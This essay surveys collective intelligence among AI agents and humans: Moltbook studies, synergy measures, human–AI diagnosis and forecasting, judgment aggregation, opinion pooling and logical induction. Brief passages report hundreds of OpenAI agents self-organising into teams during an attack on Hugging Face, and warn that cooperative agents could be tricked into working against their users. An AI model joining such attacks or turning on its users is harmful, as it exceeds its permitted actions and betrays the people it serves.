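Moltbook's agents had no reason to answer the exam questions. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the site offers no reward for taking part, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes posting there as optional, alongside the agents' main work for their owners. The fact that most of the 2,158 questions went unanswered therefore doesn't show that the agents can't reason together.

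The planted hard questions also received far fewer comments than ordinary posts. Only 1.6% of them got one, while 40% of posts in the site's first six weeks did, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. The best predictor of a reply was the author's karma, a reputation score, and agents mostly ignored newcomers who had none. Agents may therefore have ignored some of the questions because they came from unknown accounts, rather than because they were difficult.

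The test still answers the question for Moltbook as it is, because a group that ignores a problem hasn't solved it, but it doesn't show what the same agents would do if they had a reason to try.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the agents' behavior before and after several changes to the site's instructions. When the site told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours, the number of posts grew so quickly that the share that received a comment fell from 90% to 32%. A limit on what new agents could do cut their first-day activity by 88%. But agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. If the checklist had told them to answer open questions, they would probably have left far fewer unanswered.

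Moltbook has an enormous number of contributions but no working process for combining them. In 86% of discussions, nobody replied to a comment, and 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. More replies wouldn't necessarily have made the group more intelligent, because 65% of comments didn't support, dispute or restate the post they answered, according to an automated classification. Agents could have used votes to pick out the useful comments, but 97% of comments received none.

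### Who is really posting?

The famous posts may not show what agents do by themselves. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were steering by looking at when they posted. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will do so at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average:

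$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Ning Li classified agents by the coefficient of variation of the time between their posts, counting those below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. An agent that posts after 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of 0.18. One that posts three times within half an hour and then waits most of a day could have the same 4-hour average but a coefficient above 1.5. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15% looked autonomous, 55% human-influenced and 30% fell in between. None of six viral topics, including the crustacean religion and the claims of consciousness, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

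The percentages are less certain than they look. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents posted irregularly, but often less than a minute apart, and took this as a sign of automated scripts. No person types that fast, so irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was steering the agent. Ning Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown caused by a security breach, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li reports in one place that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that agents on a schedule did.

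*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) argues, more cautiously, that outsiders can't tell whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person or simply a person posting. Even a fully automated agent may not be autonomous, since its owner can still choose its subjects and goals. A few owners also account for much of the site's content. In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts between June and September, up from 6% when the site first became popular.

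### Do the agents influence each other?

Researchers disagree about whether agents in a large population adapt to one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tracked the meaning of agents' posts over time and found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and that the site developed no lasting leaders or shared memory. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,000 agents over about the same period and reported nearly the opposite: agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them.

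The two results may be compatible if agents copy a community's style without taking up its ideas. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) also reports patterns familiar from human communities, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. But a feed that shows popular posts to more agents could produce that pattern even if no agent learned from another.

Lai and colleagues followed 30,076 active agents over a longer period and found that each agent's output grew less varied over the weeks, while different agents' output grew slightly more similar. A minority stayed original, and their owners tended to supply unusual material from their own lives and change it when the agent began repeating itself. The finding about owners comes from interviews with 11 of them and a survey of 53, so it may not hold for owners in general. It suggests that some of the variety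 on Moltbook comes from people, and that the agents may not be able to replace that variety by talking to each other.

### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

A group can look coordinated when its members are only reacting to the same events. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a way to distinguish this from real coordination, based on whether the group carries information that its members separately do not.

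Suppose two people each toss a coin and win a prize if the coins match. We can learn whether they won by seeing both coins, which gives us one bit of information, but seeing only one coin gives us none. In information theory, information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. If both people instead reported the result of the same toss, their reports would be redundant, because we would learn as much from either one as from both.

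Riedl applied this to a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten reason identically, they raise and lower their guesses together, and the sum is always a multiple of ten. To reach a target of 57, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

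One of Riedl's measures compares the whole group with its parts:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target, and $I$ is the information that the first quantity carries about the second. If $S$ is positive, the group's error carries more information about its next error than the sum of what the individual guesses carry. The measure can miss synergy when agents' guesses overlap, because the sum counts the shared information more than once. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of agents and compared the results with data shuffled to remove any real coordination.

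Riedl ran the game 600 times with GPT-4.1 under three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with an occupation, personality and values. In the third, they received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He found signs of synergy in all three, but only the third produced groups whose members took on stable, different roles and moved towards the target together. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, which suggests that a group needs members who do different things while aiming at the same goal.

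The evidence for synergy in any single game is fairly weak. On the measure above, only about 3.5% of the games passed a test that 5% should pass by chance, so the finding depends on combining small effects across hundreds of games. Telling the agents to think about others changed how they coordinated but did not significantly raise their success rate. In preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent cut the odds of success by about 8%, so larger groups found it harder to coordinate. Qwen3, one of the other models Riedl tried, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to coordinate.

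Synergy is also different from passing the best-member test. Riedl doesn't claim that his groups beat a single agent, which could easily find the target by halving the range after each answer. Conversely, the three doctors could pass the best-member test without conferring, so there would be no coordination to measure. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests like Riedl's for anyone who says that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts. Such a test would be hard to run on Moltbook, because the site has no common target against which to measure the group's error.

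### Agents that learned to work together

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and organised themselves into teams without being told to. By contrast, Moltbook's agents mostly couldn't keep a count going.

Training probably explains part of the difference. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. According to Noam Brown, earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He called cooperation "a very difficult thing to train". The newer agents organise themselves to suit the task, whereas developers usually imposed a structure on earlier systems. The agents that formed teams in July did so without being told to, but they had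 practised working with others.

They also had a common task, which Moltbook's agents lack, and they ran on different models, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the teamwork came from training. A common task doesn't seem to be enough, since Anthropic's groups had one when they built online games, and every game was bad.

Training agents to cooperate has its own risks. Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink. Agents that readily cooperate might also cooperate with strangers they meet online, who could trick them into working against their own users.

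## Do people and AI systems together do better than either alone?

In most experiments so far, groups of people and AI systems have not done better than the better of the two alone. They should do better if people and AI systems know different things and make different mistakes, and some of the variety on Moltbook does seem to come from the agents' owners.

### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did a task, both separately and together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation. On this scale, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 worse than whichever did better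 alone, the person or the AI, so on average the pairs failed the best-member test.

The result depended on the task and on who was better at it.

| | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

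The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved such tasks. The results in the last two rows are more certain. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the same experiment used fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only when they are good at the task themselves.

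Every experiment had to test the person and the AI separately, which excluded tasks that neither could do alone. A collective might be most useful on those tasks.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were older than today's chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in these the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 excluding outliers. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models. Still, better AI doesn't seem to have been enough to make the pair outperform its stronger member.

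Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is assembly rather than aggregation. This result is promising, but the evidence is weak because the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

### Advice or independent votes?

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie.

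They simulated the second method by recombining recorded judgments from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, faked videos and misleading headlines. The method beat AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the person was wrong and the AI was right. People who received the AI's answer as advice adopted it in only 34% of these cases, whereas an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71%. In another 13 cases, the person was right and the AI was wrong. People who received advice kept their correct answer in 80% of these, while tiebreakers rejected the AI's error in only 47%. Per 100 cases, the tiebreaker therefore corrected about eight more of the person's errors than advice did, but accepted about four more of the AI's errors.

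The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it doesn't always beat the AI alone. It also depends on people having some skill at the task. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did barely better than chance, advice with an explanation sometimes worked better than this method.

Advice from newer systems can still mislead doctors. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that an AI agent helped physicians correct their mistakes, especially with extremely rare diseases, but that the physicians sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the agent's wrong one.

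### Pooling diagnoses

Yes-or-no votes are easy to count, but a doctor diagnosing chest pain can choose from thousands of possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found a way to combine such open-ended answers. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on each other's cases, and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

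The first problem was that people give the same disease different names. Software matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that gives all the synonyms for a disease one identification number. Each diagnosis then received one point from every list that put it first, half a point from every list that put it second, a third of a point for third place, and so on. Suppose a doctor and two models produce these lists:

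| | Doctor | Model A | Model B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 2.00 |
| Pneumonia | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 1.83 |
| Heart failure | – | 3rd | 1st | 1.33 |

The clot comes first, although neither model ranked it as the most likely diagnosis. Zöller and colleagues also multiplied each list's points by a weight, which they learned from a fifth of the cases and tested on the rest. Contributors got more weight for correct diagnoses, especially when the others were wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one, because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

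Four of the five models did better than the average physician, but adding a single physician improved all five. Mixed groups also did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Combining them helped because physicians and models missed different diagnoses. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician listed it in about a third of those cases, and a group of five physicians in more than half. When two models were both wrong, they also chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did.

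The best model gained the least from a doctor's help, and all five models are now old, so a doctor might add much less to a current one. The cases were also teaching material that editors had selected, and everything relevant was already written down. Zöller and colleagues think the gains would probably be smaller in a real clinic.

### Forecasting

Forecasting offers a more recent test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The institute acknowledges this and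 plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. A year earlier they had led by 20. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. People may still have an advantage on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters.

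Some AI forecasts already combine human and AI judgment. When ForecastBench takes a question from a prediction market, it gives entrants the market price. Dominus (2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price by August. An AI that starts from the price and adjusts it slightly relies heavily on people's judgment.

Deliberately combining human and AI forecasts has had mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did somewhat worse than prediction markets on heavily traded questions. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.126 for the system and 0.111 for the markets. Combining the system's forecasts with the markets' gave better forecasts than either alone. But in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models tried to pick the new ventures that would raise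 the most money, and simple combinations of their forecasts did not beat the best model. Several models' picks captured over 83% of the value of the top five ventures, while the best person's captured 50%.

Letting people consult a model does not reliably produce better results than the model alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) is a pilot study in which teams of three made forecasts on a prediction market. Most of the people who had a model's help matched the model or did worse.

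### When does a person still improve the answer?

The two mixtures probably had different results because the market was nearly as accurate as any rival to the AI could be, while the people picking ventures were much less accurate than the models.

Suppose a person and an AI estimate the same number, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The person's typical error is $h$, the AI's is $a$, and their errors have a correlation of $r$. The weighted average with the smallest error gives the person a weight of:

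$$w = \frac{a^2 - r\,h\,a}{h^2 + a^2 - 2\,r\,h\,a}$$

This is positive only if:

$$r < \frac{a}{h}$$

If the AI's errors are half as large as the person's, the person's input improves the estimate as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. The table shows what happens as the AI improves if the person's typical error is 10 and the correlation stays at 0.3.

| AI's error | Person's best weight | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
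|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 8.06 | 8.06 |
| 6 | 18% | 5.72 | 6.56 |
| 4 | 4% | 3.98 | 5.92 |
| 3 | 0% | 3.00 | 5.63 |

As the AI improves, the person's estimate remains useful for longer than we might expect, but only if it is given the right weight. Once the AI's error has fallen to 6, a plain average of the two estimates is already less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI's error reaches 4, the person contributes too little to be worth much effort.

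Adding more people increases the gain, but the gain still disappears at the same level of AI error. If the AI's error is 6, adding a hundred such people whose errors also have a correlation of 0.3 with each other would reduce the combined error to about 5.0. If the AI's error is 3, even a hundred of them would add nothing, because averaging can't remove the part of their error that they share with the AI.

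Votes have a similar limit. Berger's method gives the same result as a majority vote between two people and an AI, so the two people can overrule the AI. If each person is right 70% of the time and all three make independent mistakes, then under the log-odds rule the people should be able to overrule the AI only if it is right less than 84.5% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, the vote does worse than the AI alone.

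*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors differ from the group's can help the group more than a stronger one who repeats what it already has. Abels and Lenaerts found this kind of benefit in 2025 in crowds of 2 to 16 members. Their crowds mixing people and AI models beat both all-human and all-AI crowds because the models were more accurate and the people more varied, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

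Getting the weights right is harder in practice, because results from an older model can be useless for a new one. If a hospital learned its weights with GPT-4 and kept them after switching to a much better model, it would trust its doctors too much.

### Does AI assistance make people more alike?

AI can also change how correlated people's forecasts are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes AI as a new kind of social influence, a single authoritative source that many forecasters consult privately. If they all ask the same model before answering, they may appear independent while repeating one opinion.

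The clearest evidence that AI help narrows the range of what people produce comes from creative work. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

The evidence from forecasting is less clear. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) tested whether help from a language model makes people's forecasts so similar that the crowd's average becomes less accurate. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Boosts Human Forecasting Accuracy by 24-28%*, the help made individuals more accurate, and the data did not consistently show that it made the crowd less accurate.

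In one experiment on cancer diagnosis, AI help made people's remaining errors more varied. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports that people without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. People who had AI help during the task shared fewer mistakes and gained more from voting.

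These findings can all be true. When people share a misconception that the AI doesn't have, its advice removes that error. A story has no correct version, so advice from one source mainly makes writers' stories more alike. For questions with right answers, the danger is that when the AI is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. Asking people for their own answer first, as Berger and colleagues do, avoids this.

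### Merging opinions through a language model

A town deciding whether to close its main street to cars can't score the answers against the truth. It needs a position that people with different values can accept. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system for finding one, the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. It works in four steps:

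1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predictions to select the best drafts.
3. The members rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
4. The language model writes new versions that respond to the criticisms, and the members choose between them.

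In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. That lead is modest, because the mediators were other participants rather than trained professionals. A statement can also win support by being vague, and people who agree on a statement may still disagree on a decision. But unlike a vote, the machine lets a minority change the wording of the result, even if the minority can't change which side wins.

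Members of these groups never talk to each other. The company Unanimous AI developed conversational swarms to help large groups hold a conversation. A discussion among a hundred people is nearly impossible, so the system divides them into rooms of about five. An AI agent in each room picks out the main arguments and passes them to an agent in another room, which introduces them into the conversation there. A good argument can spread through the whole group without everyone having to listen to everyone else.

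In a 2024 study by the company's researchers, groups of about 35 people took an IQ test this way and scored 128, compared with 100 for a typical member and 115 for a simple vote. The higher score than the vote suggests that the conversation improved the groups' answers. But the best of 35 randomly chosen people would usually have an IQ of just over 130, so the groups probably didn't beat their best members.

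In another test, 25 to 30 basketball fans used a swarm to predict 50 games against the bookmakers' point spread, and got 62% right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68% when the researchers left out the games the fans had discussed least, but choosing which games to count after seeing the results makes success look more certain than it is. Most of the published evidence for conversational swarms comes from Unanimous AI, which sells them, so independent tests would be stronger evidence than more results from the company.

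### What people add besides accuracy

A person whose estimate no longer improves the average may still be necessary because they can give the group new facts. In the search for a drug for a rare lung disease, a patient might notice a side effect that isn't in any record yet, and a nurse can listen to somebody's lungs. An AI could use these facts as well as a person could. The calculation above covers only answers to the same question, so it leaves out this kind of local knowledge.

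Unlike an AI system, a human expert can also be held legally responsible for a decision, as Berger and colleagues point out. They add that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight where the stakes are high. However, if a doctor approves a treatment without being able to judge it, her approval lets the patient sue her but doesn't make the treatment any safer.

Somebody also has to decide what the group is trying to achieve. A drug that adds four months of life but causes constant nausea may be worth taking for one patient and not for another. An AI might predict each patient's choice very well, but that doesn't give it the right to choose for them. Cui and Yasseri make a stronger claim, that AI can't be an ethical decision-maker because it lacks intentions, care and responsibility. Even if that claim is wrong, the patient still has the right to decide.

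In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. In Metaculus's contest, professional forecasters had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half.

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI agents take over 90 of them and finish that part in one hour. The project now takes 11 hours, about nine times less than before. Even if the agents became a thousand times faster, it would still take just over ten. In general, if people keep a share $s$ of the original work and everything else has to wait for them, the project can't become faster by more than a factor of:

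$$\frac{1}{s}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The main way to raise the limit is to ask people only for what the group can't get any other way. The Equational Theories Project did this by leaving the hardest cases to people, and Berger's method does it by bringing in a second person only after a disagreement.

When a person's job is to catch mistakes, giving them a smaller share of the work can also make them less likely to catch those mistakes. A reviewer with ten seconds for each decision will hardly slow the agents down, but she will probably approve nearly everything they propose.

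## Can a merged system hold consistent beliefs and goals?

To act as a single intelligence, a collective needs a good deal of coherence, which is the consistency of its beliefs, goals and actions with one another and over time. But a reviewer who checks proposals one at a time can approve two that contradict each other. Similarly, a group that accepts every claim most of its members believe can end up with contradictory beliefs, even if no member holds contradictory views. The group would then have reasons both for and against the same action.

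### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three contributors to the lung drug project must judge whether the drug reaches lung tissue (P) and whether it is safe for these patients (Q). They agree to start a trial only if both are true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctor | yes | no | no |
| Statistician | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A group can accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q" even when each contributor is consistent. Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges. A defendant may win if the judges vote on the verdict, but lose if they vote separately on whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it.

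*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example. Three co-owners of a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will buy it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each owner doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the purchase. But each point has a two-to-one majority, so the group's judgments imply that it should buy the guard.

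Majority voting produces consistent judgments when the questions are unrelated. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) explains that majority judgments can contradict each other when the group votes on three or more statements that can't all be true together, but would be consistent if any one were removed, such as "P", "Q" and "not both P and Q".

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether some other voting rule would avoid the problem. They proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

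- It works for every combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- It treats all members alike, so it doesn't matter who holds which views.
- It treats all statements alike, and its verdict on each statement depends only on who accepts that statement.
- The group's judgments are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

The drug example is enough to prove the theorem for three members. P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters, so a rule that treats members and statements alike must give the same verdict on all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group still contradicts itself, because it has to answer every question and so must accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q".

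Giving better contributors more weight doesn't solve the problem. List reports that Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later proved that if a rule may treat members differently but must meet the other conditions, one member decides everything. So a weighted vote can still produce contradictions unless one contributor outweighs all the others combined.

### Ways out and their costs

A group that wants consistent judgments has to give up at least one of the conditions.

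| Rule | Result in the drug example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on P and Q, then deduce the rest | Start the trial | The group can overrule a majority, or even everyone, on the conclusion |
| Let one member decide | Depends on the member | The group ignores what the others know |
| Settle statements in a fixed order, keeping each consistent with the last | Depends on the order | Whoever sets the order can influence the result |
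| Accept only what more than two thirds support | No decision on any of the three statements | Stalemate |
| Choose the consistent set of views closest to the members' views | A tie between the three members' own views | The group needs a tie-breaker |

The first rule also gives members a reason to lie. The doctor opposes the trial because she thinks the drug is unsafe. If she lies and says that it doesn't reach the lungs, P loses its majority and the trial doesn't go ahead. Members may also disagree about which statements are the premises. Someone who is sure that the drug won't help might infer that P or Q is false, instead of starting from P and Q.

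The two-thirds rule works because any three groups that each contain more than two thirds of the members have at least one member in common. If the group accepted "P", "Q" and "not both", that member would have to believe all three, which no consistent person does. In general, if the largest set of statements that clash in this way has $k$ members, the required share of votes must be more than:

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

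For ten such statements, the group would need more than 90% support for each, so it would often decide nothing.

The last rule in the table comes from computer science research on belief merging, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* compares with List and Pettit's problem. For each possible group view, the rule counts the statements on which each member disagrees, adds up these counts, and picks the view with the lowest total.

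Simple majority voting also produces consistent results if the members' views are similar enough. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for each statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose views are consistent. Discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

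List thinks the most promising option is to stop deciding each statement only by the votes on it. AI collectives are well suited to this because software can do the deductions this requires, as it did for most of the implications in the Equational Theories Project. The agents that solved the Towers of Hanoi voted in a fixed order, treating earlier moves as settled. That prevents contradictions, but an early mistake affects everything that follows.

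### Can a group have consistent goals?

The marquis de Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also found that majorities can have circular preferences. Suppose three directors of a research fund rank three diseases:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | asthma | malaria | cancer |
| Director 2 | malaria | cancer | asthma |
| Director 3 | cancer | asthma | malaria |

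Two of the three directors prefer asthma to malaria, two prefer malaria to cancer, and two prefer cancer to asthma. If they first choose between asthma and malaria and then compare the winner with cancer, cancer wins. If they start with malaria and cancer, asthma wins. An agent with such preferences could pay a small fee to switch from asthma to cancer, another to switch to malaria and a third to switch back to asthma, ending up where it started but with less money.

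Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings the members might have, and always produces a consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
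- No single member always gets their way.

List shows that this is a special case of the problem with judgments, because we can rewrite a ranking as linked statements such as "asthma research is better than malaria research".

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so a group can avoid it by using scores. If a team of agents wants to make a program faster, a verifier can time every version and rank the versions consistently by their times. But this works only because the agents share a goal. When people want different things, adding up their scores requires a common scale, and there is no agreed way to compare one person's ten points with another's.

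### The trouble with averaging probabilities

Groups can avoid List and Pettit's theorem by using probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments. In the drug example, if we count each "yes" as 100% and each "no" as 0%, the averages are 67% for P, 67% for Q and 33% for both. These averages are consistent, and the contradiction returns only if the group rounds each one to a yes or no. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that the same kinds of conditions that lead to dictatorship when a group combines yes-or-no judgments lead to averaging when it combines probabilities.

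Averaging has a different problem. Suppose two contributors each think events X and Y are independent, so learning whether one happened wouldn't change their estimate of the other. The first gives each event a probability of 0.9, and the second gives each 0.1.

| | First contributor | Second contributor | Average | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
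| X only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Y only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The average probability that X and Y both happen is 0.41. The average probability of each event is 0.5, so the probability of both would be 0.25 if they were independent. The group therefore believes in a connection between X and Y that neither contributor believes in.

If the contributors average their probabilities and the group then learns that X has happened, its probability for Y rises from 0.5 to 0.82 (0.41 divided by 0.5). If the contributors learn about X before they average, neither changes their mind about Y and the group stays at 0.5. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that somebody who controls when the news arrives could use this to manipulate the group.

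The rise to 0.82 may be justified. If nobody knows which contributor is better informed, X happening is evidence that the first one is, because she expected it, and so it also supports her opinion about Y. If we reweight the contributors by the probability each gave to X, the group reaches 0.82 even when they learn about X before we combine their opinions. A prediction market makes the same adjustment when money moves to the traders who were right.

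Dietrich and List doubt that a group has to treat events as independent whenever its members do, because some independence is accidental. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, think a rational group should, citing an argument that it could otherwise accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, the group might follow its members in treating X and Y as independent and charge 25 cents for a bet that pays \$1 if both happen. If it then used the average of its members' probabilities that both happen to buy the bet back for 41 cents, it would lose 16 cents for certain.

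Logarithmic pooling avoids both problems in this example. It takes the geometric mean of the contributors' probabilities for each complete possibility $\omega$, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two contributors with equal weight:

$$p(\omega) = \frac{\sqrt{p_1(\omega)\,p_2(\omega)}}{\sum_{\omega'} \sqrt{p_1(\omega')\,p_2(\omega')}}$$

X and Y are independent in the last column of the table. This method also always gives the same result whether contributors learn shared news before or after pooling.

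However, logarithmic pooling doesn't always preserve independence. Suppose two contributors agree that X and Y are independent and that each has a probability of 0.5. They disagree only about Z, which can happen only if X and Y both do. If both happen, one contributor thinks Z is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely. Because of this disagreement about Z, logarithmic pooling gives X a probability of 0.44, although both contributors said 0.5, and X and Y are no longer independent. Logarithmic pooling also gives a possibility zero probability if any single contributor does.

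Neither method suits contributors with separate evidence. If two experts start at 50% and different evidence moves each of them to 90%, the group should be at about 99%, but both methods give 90%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities and rescaling in such cases. The right method therefore depends on how much information the contributors share, which no one can tell from the probabilities alone.

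### A market whose beliefs become consistent

All these methods assume that each contributor's probabilities are consistent to begin with. Nobody's are, at least about mathematics, because that would mean being certain of every theorem before anyone has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, designed a system that starts with inconsistent beliefs about mathematical statements and becomes consistent as it runs. It is a market inside a single computer program, and works roughly like this:

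1. Each day, a theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a list.
2. Simple programs called traders offer to buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays \$1 if its statement is true.
3. The system looks for prices at which the traders' combined bets could make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. These prices are its probabilities.
4. The next day, another trader joins the market.

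Garrabrant and colleagues call a system a logical inductor if no trader that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition forces the prices to become consistent. If shares in "P" always cost 40 cents and shares in "not P" always cost 50 cents, a trader could spend 90 cents every day on a pair that is certain to pay \$1, and its profits would grow without limit. Similarly, if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Every price in a logical inductor therefore settles, and the final prices are consistent with each other and with everything the prover will ever prove.

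*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a companion paper, compares the proof of consistency to Dutch book arguments, which show that people with inconsistent probabilities can accept bets that are certain to lose them money. The final prices also avoid 0% and 100% for statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it more important that the beliefs become reasonable early, often long before the prover settles the question.

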